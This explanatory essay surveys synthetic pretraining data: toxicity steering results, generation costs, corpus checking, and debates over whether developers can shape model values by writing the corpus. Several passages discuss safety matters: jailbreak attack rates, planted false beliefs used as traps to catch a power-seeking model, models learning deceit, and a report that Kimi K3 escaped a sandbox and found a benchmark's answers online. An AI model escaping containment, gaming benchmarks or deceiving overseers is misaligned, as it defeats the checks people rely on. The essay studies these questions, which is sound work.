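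The team used steering to suppress toxicity, which shifts some of the model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. They also tried training the model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic classifier produced the toxicity scores below, which range from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much each treatment damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

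| Training text | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | Pairs of answers | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
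| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | Pairs of answers | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan posts made the model more toxic before steering, but weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model steered the same way, at almost the same loss. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text and became less effective above that. Fine-tuning on good examples alone gave a much smaller benefit, with a first toxicity score of 37.6, compared with 39.3 for the clean model.

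Li and colleagues say this gives a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter out toxic text, which is too strong a claim for results from small models and a single source of abuse. Their evidence on jailbreaks is also thin. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the one trained on 4chan, a difference that could easily be chance. The measured support for the mechanism is more modest than the effect on toxicity. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations identified toxic text, on average, only about one percentage point more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. But accuracy rose more in the parts of the model where the classifiers did best, and steering uses those parts.

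### Do the findings conflict?

Maini and colleagues and the Harvard team both assume that post-training suppresses harmful behavior without removing it. They also agree that a model should learn about harmful content in pretraining. In both studies, models that had seen only clean text did worse later. They disagree on how to present that content. Maini and colleagues add explanations and refusals so that the base model behaves better from the start. The Harvard team leaves the content unchanged, so the base model behaves worse but responds better to later treatment.

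The choice matters a great deal to a developer who releases a model for anyone to download, because steering takes place while the model runs and a user can leave it out. Without steering, the Harvard team's model would be more toxic than one trained on clean text. The team also didn't test whether its gains would survive further fine-tuning, after which Maini and colleagues found their largest advantage over ordinary pretraining. Neither study compared raw and rewritten versions of the same harmful pages under the same post-training, which would show whether a model needs to be trained on abuse itself or only on clear descriptions of it.

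Removing discussion of AI from the training data improved the scores of Tice and colleagues' filtered model, but mostly in the base model. After post-training, the gap between the filtered and ordinary models was only 4 points, and the models trained on text about good AI conduct did much better than either. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that a model never trained on text about AI misconduct lacks the context to recognize why it is wrong. The team replied that it did not expect to recommend such filtering, partly because filtering might make models worse at advising people about the risks of AI.

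So leaving text out can limit what a model knows, but it seems to be a poor way to shape its dispositions. This is a problem for the original hope behind phi-1.5. A corpus of school-like textbooks, with no harmful content and nothing about how to respond to it, resembles the safest web pages in Maini and colleagues' experiment, and training on those alone gave the worst result. Developers who write a whole corpus would probably have to leave out examples of cruelty, fraud and deception and also include lessons about them.

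### Models trained only on synthetic text

No team in these experiments trained a model only on synthetic text and then measured its dispositions. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 99% web text. OpenAI and Anthropic started with models that were already pretrained. Maini and colleagues used the most synthetic text, including some from Cosmopedia, but combined it with ordinary web pages and code. The results show that a developer can influence a model's behavior by adding text to a web corpus. The experiments did not test whether the influence would be stronger, weaker or more predictable if the rest of the corpus were synthetic too.

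Tice and colleagues have released their questions and synthetic documents, and Pleias has released SYNTH. As a first test, a team could train two models of the same size, one on SYNTH and one on web text, add the same documents about well-behaved AIs to both, and compare how much each changes. The team would also need to train a version of each model without the documents, because a model that had read almost nothing about AI might score near 50% simply by not knowing what an AI assistant is supposed to do.

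## Reported costs and the scale reached so far

Microsoft used about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text to train phi-1.5 in 2023. Large models now train on around a thousand times as much text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a corpus of 25 trillion tokens, and Abdin and McHardy's *The Messy Reality of Scale* (2026) gives 30 trillion for Laguna S, a coding model from their company, Poolside. If developers can't generate enough text for a corpus of that size, whatever control synthetic text offers will apply only to small models or to part of a large model's training.

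Volume and price are no longer the main obstacles, but the largest synthetic corpora are mostly rewritten web pages, so their content still comes from the web.

### Trillions of tokens, mostly rewritten

The table shows how much synthetic text developers have generated for several corpora and models. The figure for Nemotron-CC, a public web corpus from NVIDIA, comes from *synthetic data powering pretraining*, a February 2026 lecture by NVIDIA researcher Eric Tramel. The figure for GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, comes from Hugging Face.

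| Corpus or model | Synthetic tokens | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia (2024) | 25 billion | Textbooks, blog posts and stories |
| SYNTH (2025) | almost 80 billion | Exercises based on encyclopedia articles |
| phi-4 (2024) | about 400 billion | Exercises, discussions and other text built from seeds |
| FinePhrase (2026) | 486 billion | Rewritten web pages |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 500 billion | Reasoning |
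| Nemotron-CC (2024) | 1.9 trillion | Rewritten web pages |
| Added for Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 2.1 trillion | Rewritten web pages |
| Poolside's corpus (2026) | 6 trillion | Rewritten and newly composed text |
| Trinity Large (2026) | over 8 trillion | Rewritten web pages and code |

The largest collections of newly composed text have about half a trillion tokens, apart from Poolside's corpus, which combines both kinds. Tramel points out that even phi-4's 400 billion tokens are far below the roughly ten trillion a leading model needs.

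Rewriting has been done on a much larger scale. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had previously rewritten only its highest-quality web pages. It then used five prompts to rewrite pages of the next quality level from 110 snapshots of the web, which produced the 2.1 trillion tokens in the table.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort in the table. Datology AI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens by rephrasing web pages, a trillion more in other languages, and 800 billion by rewriting code. The American company Arcee then trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mixture. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture once, it made up about 40% of the mixture.

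Two passes through 8 trillion tokens would nearly fill a training run of that length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well after two passes through 200 billion tokens as after one pass through 400 billion. Tramel thinks the limit is also about two passes for models like Trinity Large, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A developer could therefore already train a model of this size entirely on synthetic text, if rewritten web pages count as synthetic. None of the developers in the table has reported doing so.

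Abdin, who leads Poolside's work on synthetic data and was first author on the phi-4 report, does not favor pretraining mainly on synthetic text. Abdin describes such text as a complement to human writing, useful for spelling out reasoning and plans that a document leaves implicit. Abdin and McHardy report that synthetic text made up 13% of the pretraining mixture for Laguna XS.2, an earlier Poolside model. For phi-4, synthetic and rephrased text supplied 55% of training tokens. The two models have different purposes, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that Abdin's view changed.

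### What ten trillion tokens would cost

Hugging Face reports that it used 12.7 GPU-years and generated over a trillion tokens to find its recipe for FinePhrase. A GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year, so the total is about 111,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 9 million tokens per GPU-hour. This rate does not reliably show how much compute production takes, because the company ran 90 experiments with many different generators, some much slower than the one it chose.

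The production run is a better guide to the cost. The chosen generator, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote about 9,200 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. At that speed, 486 billion tokens should take 612 GPU-days. The run took about two weeks on 100 GPUs, or about 1,400 GPU-days, because of restarts, failures and competition for the machines.

The table shows the estimated cost of generating 10 trillion tokens at these rates, using Hugging Face's assumption of $3 per GPU-hour. It also includes two larger generators whose speed the company measured.

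| Generator | Tokens per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 10 trillion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, measured speed | 33 million | 300,000 | $0.9 million |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, pace of the actual run | 14 million | 690,000 | $2.1 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, measured speed | 22 million | 450,000 | $1.4 million |
| Gemma 3 27B, measured speed | 6 million | 1.6 million | $4.8 million |

A large generator can be inexpensive to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than four times as many parameters as the Gemma model but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. Hugging Face also almost doubled its speed per processor by splitting the model across two processors, which left more memory for handling many documents at once.

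Training costs more than most of these options. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or $6.3 million at the same hourly price. Generating 10 trillion tokens with SmolLM2 at the pace of the actual run would cost about a third of that. Generating them with Gemma 3 27B would cost about three quarters as much as the training, or considerably more than the training if failures and delays slowed it as much as they slowed FinePhrase.

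Tramel estimates the computation directly:

$$C = 6\,P_{\text{train}}D_{\text{train}} + 2\,P_{\text{gen}}D_{\text{gen}}$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{gen}}$ are the numbers of parameters the new model and the generator use per token, and $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{gen}}$ are the numbers of tokens trained on and generated. In Tramel's example, a 12-billion-parameter generator writes 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Generation then takes about 15% as much computation as training.

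If the whole corpus is synthetic and the model passes through it $k$ times, the ratio of generation to training becomes

$$\frac{P_{\text{gen}}}{3k\,P_{\text{train}}}$$

With the same two models and a single pass, generation would take half as much computation as training. If the new model used 100 billion parameters per token, the ratio would fall to 4%. Generating synthetic text therefore takes less computation relative to training when the new model is larger, as long as the generator doesn't have to grow with it.

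The formula underestimates the cost of generation. It leaves out the work of reading the source pages, and processors generating text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Tramel's estimate for a 3-billion-parameter generator on an H100 is $14 to $35 per billion tokens. Hugging Face's measured speed implies about $91 per billion tokens for a smaller generator, and the pace of its actual run implies about $207. Tramel also expects costs to fall roughly tenfold with each generation of processors, but labels all these prices as estimates.

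Writing new text would cost more, because the developer discards much of what it generates. Suppose a generator writes a draft, a critique and a revision of equal length, and the developer keeps half of the revisions. Each token kept then requires six generated tokens. At that rate, producing 10 trillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b would cost about $8 million, more than OpenAI's training run at the same hourly price. A large company could still afford this.

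### Which extra tokens help

Cheap tokens are useful only if they teach a model something new. *BeyondWeb: Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Datology AI, 2025) compares ways of adding to a limited supply of web text. The company trained billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks. In most of the tests with synthetic text, half of the training tokens were good web text.

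| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of good web text, used once | 46.2% |
| Web text and model-written continuations | 46.2% |
| Web text and summaries | 46.7% |
| Web text and Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| Web text and rephrased low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Web text and rephrased high-quality pages | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

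Simple continuations helped about as much as fresh web text. Summaries from an 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well as Cosmopedia, whose textbooks and stories came from a much larger model. Datology AI takes this as a sign that textbooks help partly because they contain more information per token, which can also be true of summaries.

The size of the generator mattered less than the generation method. Student models trained with text from a 1-billion-parameter generator scored 47.3%, compared with 48.8% for a 3-billion one and 49.2% for an 8-billion one. Of four model families used as generators, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text. In longer runs, a corpus of questions and answers raised scores only early on, while BeyondWeb's mixture of formats and styles kept raising them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb needed 23 billion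 tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus.

Datology AI concludes that simple methods may bring little benefit at great expense and that good results require "rigorous science and practical expertise". The company sells such expertise, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The comparisons also favor BeyondWeb in some ways. Its source pages were a high-quality selection from the DCLM corpus, while one rival method's came from RedPajama. Cosmopedia had only 27 billion tokens, so filling 40% of a trillion-token run meant repeating it about 15 times.

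The finding about generator size has some independent support. Niklaus and colleagues also trained models with 6.2 billion parameters and got average scores of 16.85 with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.69 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Both studies tested only rewriting, which requires less knowledge from the generator than composing new text, and the models they trained were far smaller than a leading model.

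Trinity Large is the largest practical test of Datology AI's methods. Sirovatka and colleagues cite its benchmark results as evidence for the company's approach as a whole, but those results can't show how much the synthetic text contributed.

### Enough different seeds

The cost estimates assume that a developer has source text to generate from. To make FinePhrase, Hugging Face used a language model to rewrite each of 339 million web pages in four formats. The rewrites averaged 359 tokens. At that length, ten trillion tokens would require about 7 billion pages rewritten four times each, or more than 80 rewrites of each original page.

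Tramel mocks the plan to run 5 trillion tokens through a prompt a hundred times for under $100,000. At that price, a billion tokens would cost 20 cents, a rate Tramel doesn't expect before the processors of about 2028. The more serious objection is that text in the same format eventually stops helping. Tramel cites a result from Kimi K2, a Chinese model, in which training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

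As its training runs grew, Poolside was repeating its best data so often that its models stopped improving too early. Replacing some of the repeats with rewritten versions helped consistently, although Abdin cautions against relying on the exact numbers.

Newly composed text also needs seeds. Microsoft generated a million tokens on each of phi-1.5's 20,000 topics, and 10 trillion tokens at the same rate would require 10 million topics. Pleias produced about a thousand tokens of SYNTH for each token of source text. At that ratio, 10 trillion tokens would require 10 billion source tokens, slightly more than English Wikipedia, which *It's All Training* puts at about 9 billion. Enough source text therefore exists, but it is still human writing, and a model trained on the result would learn little beyond what an encyclopedia covers.

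Developers also reuse specialized datasets when they don't have enough specialized data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model's developers trained five times on a specialized 271-billion-token collection from NVIDIA. Counting the repeats, it supplied 5.9% of the training tokens. They also trained twice on NVIDIA's 213 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers about code.

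### Checking billions of documents

*Continually self-improving AI* lists several mistakes in one generated document about glue. The document attributes the Nordic Swan Ecolabel to Sweden's environment agency instead of the Nordic Council of Ministers. It places the German glue maker UHU in the Netherlands and says the label requires 50% renewable content in adhesives, when the minimum is 20%. All three claims sound plausible, so a reader would have to look them up to find the errors.

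At FinePhrase's average length, 10 trillion tokens would make 28 billion documents. Checking them all at one a minute would take one person about 230,000 years of full-time work. People can estimate how common errors are by checking a sample, but the errors in the unchecked documents would remain.

NVIDIA combines automatic checks with human review of samples, which adds to the cost. To improve its models' command of Indian languages, it had a model translate English documents into twelve of them and kept only the translations that passed a quality check, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Human reviewers read samples to improve the prompts and checks. NVIDIA also used a model to filter one dataset of web text again before release. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that this removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark scores.

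A generator also makes more mistakes when its task is too difficult. Abdin's rule of thumb is that it falls back on its biases and loses accuracy and variety. Poolside's answer is to break the task into steps. For a novel, a model might first decide the setting, characters and plot, then write the chapters in order. The extra steps make the text more expensive, and someone still has to decide that the corpus should contain novels.

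### Subjects nobody thinks to list

NVIDIA has kept adding synthetic datasets from one model to the next, which illustrates Tramel's objection that nobody could list everything a model should know. For Nemotron 3 Super, the company released datasets on formal logic, economics and programming concepts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes the next model, adds datasets on law, factual recall and moral scenarios. Translations into Indian languages came later that year.

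These additions can work well. In a test on Nemotron 3 Nano, adding the legal datasets raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. But someone first had to decide that the model needed more law. A model trained on a corpus based largely on web text can learn about subjects its developers never considered. If they had generated the whole corpus from scratch, the model would learn about such subjects only where the generated text happened to include them.

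### Guessing at gpt-oss from outside

Outsiders often have to guess whether a company trained a model mainly on synthetic text. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. Goedecke argued in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* that OpenAI had probably trained them on a "heavily filtered or synthetic dataset", as Microsoft had done with Phi. Goedecke works at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but says the argument rests only on public information.

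Part of the evidence was that the models did well on many benchmarks but badly on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts on which phi-4 had also done badly. They seemed to know much more about science than about popular culture. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the development of the Phi models, had also moved from Microsoft to OpenAI in late 2024. Goedecke suggested safety as the motive, because a company can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

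OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune the released models to get around refusals, and that it would be unable to revoke access. In its brief description of the pretraining data, OpenAI mentions trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and says it filtered out harmful content, especially about dangerous biology. It doesn't say there whether any of the text was synthetic.

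The weak general knowledge has other possible explanations. A focus on science and coding would leave less room for popular culture even if people had written every page. gpt-oss-120b also uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, which may limit how well it recalls facts. Bubeck's move gave OpenAI someone who knew how to build such a corpus, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built one. Goedecke also overstates the precedent by saying that Microsoft trained the Phi models exclusively on synthetic text.

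OpenAI could have generated trillions of tokens for less than it spent on training, so cost doesn't rule out the idea that the gpt-oss models were pretrained mainly on synthetic text. Outsiders could look for more evidence by comparing the models' wrong answers to obscure questions with those of older OpenAI models. If the same invented dates and names appeared unusually often in both, the gpt-oss models were probably trained on text that an older model had written. But OpenAI could have used that text in post-training, so even a close match would not show that it was used in pretraining.

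## Arguments over whether writing the whole corpus gives control

None of the experiments so far tested a leading model whose developers wrote its whole corpus, so the case for writing one rests largely on argument. Two writers made that case in 2024, after the Phi models had shown that mostly synthetic corpora were practical. Both thought that whoever writes the corpus can shape what a model becomes, but they disagreed about whether the corpus should contain bad behavior.

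### Millidge's sheltered model

In May 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that synthetic text would give developers a new way to control models. His argument has three premises. First, developers design the process that produces a synthetic corpus and can in principle audit the corpus, while they know little about what a web crawl contains. Second, a jailbreak can bring out only knowledge or behavior that a model acquired in training. Third, models learn values from examples, so developers can write examples for many circumstances, test the model in new ones and revise the corpus.

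Millidge concludes that such a model would have only the values its developers chose, and that nobody could jailbreak it because it would have nothing hidden to bring out. An attacker could still train it on the material left out of its training data, but would already need to have that material.

Developers could also use a synthetic corpus to set traps by including small falsehoods about the world. For example, it could describe certain software flaws as still exploitable when engineers have already fixed them, or certain peptide makers as accepting every order when they actually screen their customers. A model trying to seize power would attempt to use these false opportunities, and developers monitoring them would catch it.

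### Dearnaley's labeled characters

*A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (Dearnaley, 2024) proposes teaching models good conduct during pretraining, with no post-training. AGI is AI about as capable as people, and ASI is AI far more capable. The "bitter lesson" is computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more data and computation tend to beat ingenious ones. Dearnaley argues that models learn to imitate deception and power-seeking from human writing. Post-training makes this behavior less likely, but some prompts can still elicit it.

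In the simplest version of the proposal, every character in the corpus has the one goal the developer wants the model to have. Dearnaley's example is a corpus in which everyone wants to make as many paperclips as possible. A user who wanted the resulting model to play a character with any other motive would have to explain from first principles how a mind could want something else, and perhaps promise the model paperclips.

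Dearnaley rejects this version as a way to teach benevolence, because a corpus of purely benevolent characters could not portray real people. A model trained on it might misunderstand humans, treat them as impostors or try to change their nature. The full proposal therefore portrays humans realistically and adds AI characters who always act for humanity's well-being. Special markers enclose everything an AI character says, does or thinks, and an AI narrator comments on selfish human acts. When the trained model generates text, software starts it inside the AI markers and stops it if it leaves them. The model can predict what a desperate thief would say, but it can produce the thief's words only by having an AI character quote them, and that character can cut the thief off.

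Maini and colleagues later found that training on only the safest web pages gave worse results than adding explanations of harmful pages. This result favors Dearnaley's approach to bad behavior over Millidge's.

### Leaving things out

Millidge's second premise is more plausible for isolated facts, such as election results, than for skills. A programmer who thoroughly understands how software handles memory can work out ways to break it without reading a hacking manual, and a capable model may be able to do the same.

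AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus of Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the environments where the model practiced tasks by reinforcement learning. It kept general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, after which it could no longer restrict who used them.

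The released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

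Leaving a subject out might work better in a corpus written from scratch. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so K3.1 Pro may have kept whatever Kimi K3 knew about hacking. Moonshot also changed the corpus and the practice tasks together, so the scores don't show how much the corpus mattered. But a developer who wrote every page would still want the model to program well, and much of hacking is programming. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

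A model can also come across omitted material after training. Constantin recalls that Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in August and found a benchmark's answers online. Users can also paste a technical paper into a prompt. Millidge's point that an attacker must already have the material is a weak reply, because a capable model could explain a paper the attacker doesn't understand and combine it with others. Omission is most useful when the missing facts are hard to find and the model can't search for them.

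Leaving bad behavior out of the corpus may not prevent jailbreaks either. In the LessWrong discussion of Tice and colleagues' experiments, one commenter hoped that developers could tie malice to incompetence in pretraining, so that anyone who made the model malicious would also make it incompetent. Another replied that an attacker could ask the model to play a genius villain.

In work published in July 2026, Anthropic studied an alternative to leaving dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful ends, out of the training data. It isolated this knowledge in modules of the model that developers can switch on or off. A company could then give vetted biologists access to knowledge that it withholds from everyone else. If it published the weights, it would have to remove those modules first, and the remaining model might still infer or look up some of what they contained.

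### Putting things in

One commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that designing whatever generates the data "ends up containing most of the hard part". Someone first has to define good conduct, and the examples then have to teach it well enough that the model applies it in situations nobody described.

Dearnaley called this a fair comment, but replied that the corpus would come from a long process of writing, filtering and editing, not from a single design. People would first decide how a good AI should behave, including in awkward cases. Authors and journalists would write and debate a small reference set, perhaps 0.01% of the corpus, and models would produce the rest. Developers would start by training models on smaller corpora and use the models' failures to find mistakes in the text.

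Dearnaley put the corpus for an AGI at up to a quadrillion tokens, or about ten billion books. Paying human authors $10,000 a book would cost $100 trillion. Models could write and repeatedly review the text for about $40 billion at 2024 prices. The reference set would be a million books, which at $10,000 each would cost another $10 billion.

The commenter still doubted that existing minds could write the data directly without some mathematical way to recognize what a being is trying to do. Dearnaley answered that reviewing text is at least easier than controlling a running AI. A document can't adapt to evade its reviewers, and they can always go back and try again. This is a real advantage, but it helps only if the reviewers can recognize mistakes.

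Another commenter argued that people make systematic errors when they describe what they value, that models helping them will add errors of their own, and that a model trained on the result is less likely than usual to be much help in finding those errors.

Such errors would also weaken the safeguard of having several models check one another. Dearnaley calculated that if each model acts from the wrong motive 1% of the time, a majority of three would do so only about 0.03% of the time. This assumes the models fail independently. If half of each model's failures came from flaws in the corpus that misled all three at once, the majority would fail at least 0.5% of the time, more than 16 times as often.

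Dearnaley accepted the objection and added correlated errors to the post's list of problems. The remaining hope is that the first model would be good enough to want its own flaws corrected and to help build a better successor. That may be achievable, but it is less than control, because the successor's values would depend partly on the first model's judgment.

There is also a dispute over what models can learn from examples. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* argues that models learn deceit by copying it from pretraining text. Training would not preserve a deceptive habit that appeared only after release, because the habit would receive no credit during training. If this is right, a corpus that always labels deceit as wrong would address the main source of deceit in models.

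A commenter on *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* objected that training puts no pressure on how a model behaves in situations the training text never covers. The commenter gave the example of a model encountering a convincing argument against the proposal. Developers who knew of such an argument would not go ahead, so their corpus can't include an AI responding well to it. The same discussion included the suggestion that a story about a well-behaved AI could equally be about one that is only pretending.

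Dearnaley proposes showing the AI characters' private thoughts, which would make it less natural to read the characters as pretending. The objection that the corpus can't cover every situation is harder to answer, although examples can carry over to some situations they don't cover. Tice and colleagues' model improved on questions for which they had written no documents, but OpenAI found little effect on tests that were less like the training documents.

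### Recognizing planted text

A June 2026 post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that planted examples may stop working, or even do harm, as models become more aware of their own situation. A capable model might recognize the examples as fabricated, because models write them and nothing else in the corpus refers to them. Language models are good at recognizing where a text came from, and earlier research found that they can learn which documents are reliable and learn less from the others.

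The post's greater concern is that the model might conclude that its developers had deceived it. In stories such as *The Matrix*, people discover that their picture of the world is an illusion and rebel against those who created it. A model that noticed large amounts of artificial text, and gaps where other text should be, might adopt the character of a child whose parents had lied to it.

One commenter replied that no experiment supports this, and that a model seems more likely to resent its later training if it lacked good early examples than to resent its early training if it had them. Developers also don't need to deceive the model, since they could tell it that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose.

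The commenter also cited newer evidence from Slocum, Minder and colleagues' *Believe It or Not* (2025) that the apparent reliability of a document's source makes little difference to how well a model learns from it. In their main experiments, they trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to believe 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 generated documents supporting it and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

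The models usually applied the claims in related tasks. For example, the researchers tested the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F by having a model write code for a smart oven. Most of the false beliefs persisted when the model was warned that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate. Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

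These results are encouraging for Millidge's traps, since a false claim about which companies screen their orders is plausible, like the false claims that models accepted. The June post is more cautious. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of generated text, while Tice and colleagues used about 11 billion. Larger models with a more consistent picture of the world might also come to treat planted documents the way Llama treated the false law of gravity.

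Another commenter doubted that a model would single out these documents, because developers now use synthetic text for many purposes. The model would also have to recognize them during pretraining, or remember them in detail afterward. By then, the documents might already have given later training a good starting point. The author agreed with much of this, but thought that text that affects models' beliefs about the world would matter more to them than exercises that teach a skill.

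If the whole corpus is synthetic, however, planted documents would no longer stand out against human writing, so a model might have little reason to distrust them until it searched the web or talked to users. It could then discover that some of what it had learned was false. That is a particular problem for Millidge's traps, which work only if the model believes the false claims, so developers can't tell it which claims are false. Dearnaley's plan doesn't require the model to believe anything false, so its developers could be open about where the text came from.

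### Knowing what is in the corpus

Microsoft made about 400 billion tokens, or roughly 300 billion words, of synthetic text for phi-4. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 2,280 years to read it without stopping. Ten thousand people working full time could finish in about a year, which a very rich company might conceivably pay for. Reading Dearnaley's quadrillion tokens in a year would take about 25 million people.

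Developers could read a sample instead, but a sample can easily miss rare problems. Suppose phi-4's synthetic text consisted of 800 million documents of 500 tokens each, and reviewers read 10,000 of them at random without finding anything harmful. They could be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 10,000 documents were harmful, but that would still allow for about 240,000 harmful documents.

Models can read the whole corpus, and Dearnaley budgets for them to do so several times. But a reviewing model may miss the generator's errors, particularly if both learned from similar text. So the claim that developers know what is in their corpus depends on how far they can trust the models that read it.

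Developers who write the corpus can still keep a record of the seed, prompt and generator behind each document, which they cannot do with a web crawl. If one document turns out to be harmful, they can look for others made in the same way and replace them all.

Training text can also have harmful effects when each document is harmless on its own. In a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on innocuous facts about a person, such as his favorite soup and composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, although the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit. A reviewer would be even less likely to notice a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

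The model could make that inference only because it had already been trained on text about Hitler. A developer who wrote the whole corpus could prevent this particular failure by never mentioning him, but the model would then learn very little about the twentieth century.

### Who decides what goes in

Dearnaley says the method could instill any consistent set of values that a developer can illustrate with enough examples. The goal need not be a good one, as the paperclip corpus shows. Dearnaley would choose the well-being of all humanity as the goal, and warns that powerful AIs serving rival groups could lead to a race and then a war. A commenter doubted that anyone able to build such an AI would make that choice, because people in charge would prefer one that learned their own preferences.

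Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced a plan in June 2025 that raised the same problem for facts. According to Ngo's *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (2025), Musk wrote that xAI's model Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage". According to Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025), he also asked users to contribute "divisive facts" for training, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

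According to BitDegree's *Grok 3.5*, critics said the plan risked rewriting history to fit personal views. They had some reason to worry. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI acknowledged the change but called it unauthorized.

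The plan also has a technical weakness. Like any generator, Grok needs outside sources to supply facts it never learned, and it may replace correct statements with its own errors, which retraining would then reinforce.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and in October it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Neither release shows whether xAI retrained a model on a rewritten corpus. Anyone can compare a Grokipedia article with other sources and dispute it, but outsiders can't do that with a private training corpus. A slanted corpus is also harder to put right than a slanted instruction, which a company can delete in minutes, because the company would have to correct the text and train the model again. Publishing the corpus, as Pleias did with SYNTH, doesn't settle who should choose its contents, but it does let other people see what the developer chose.
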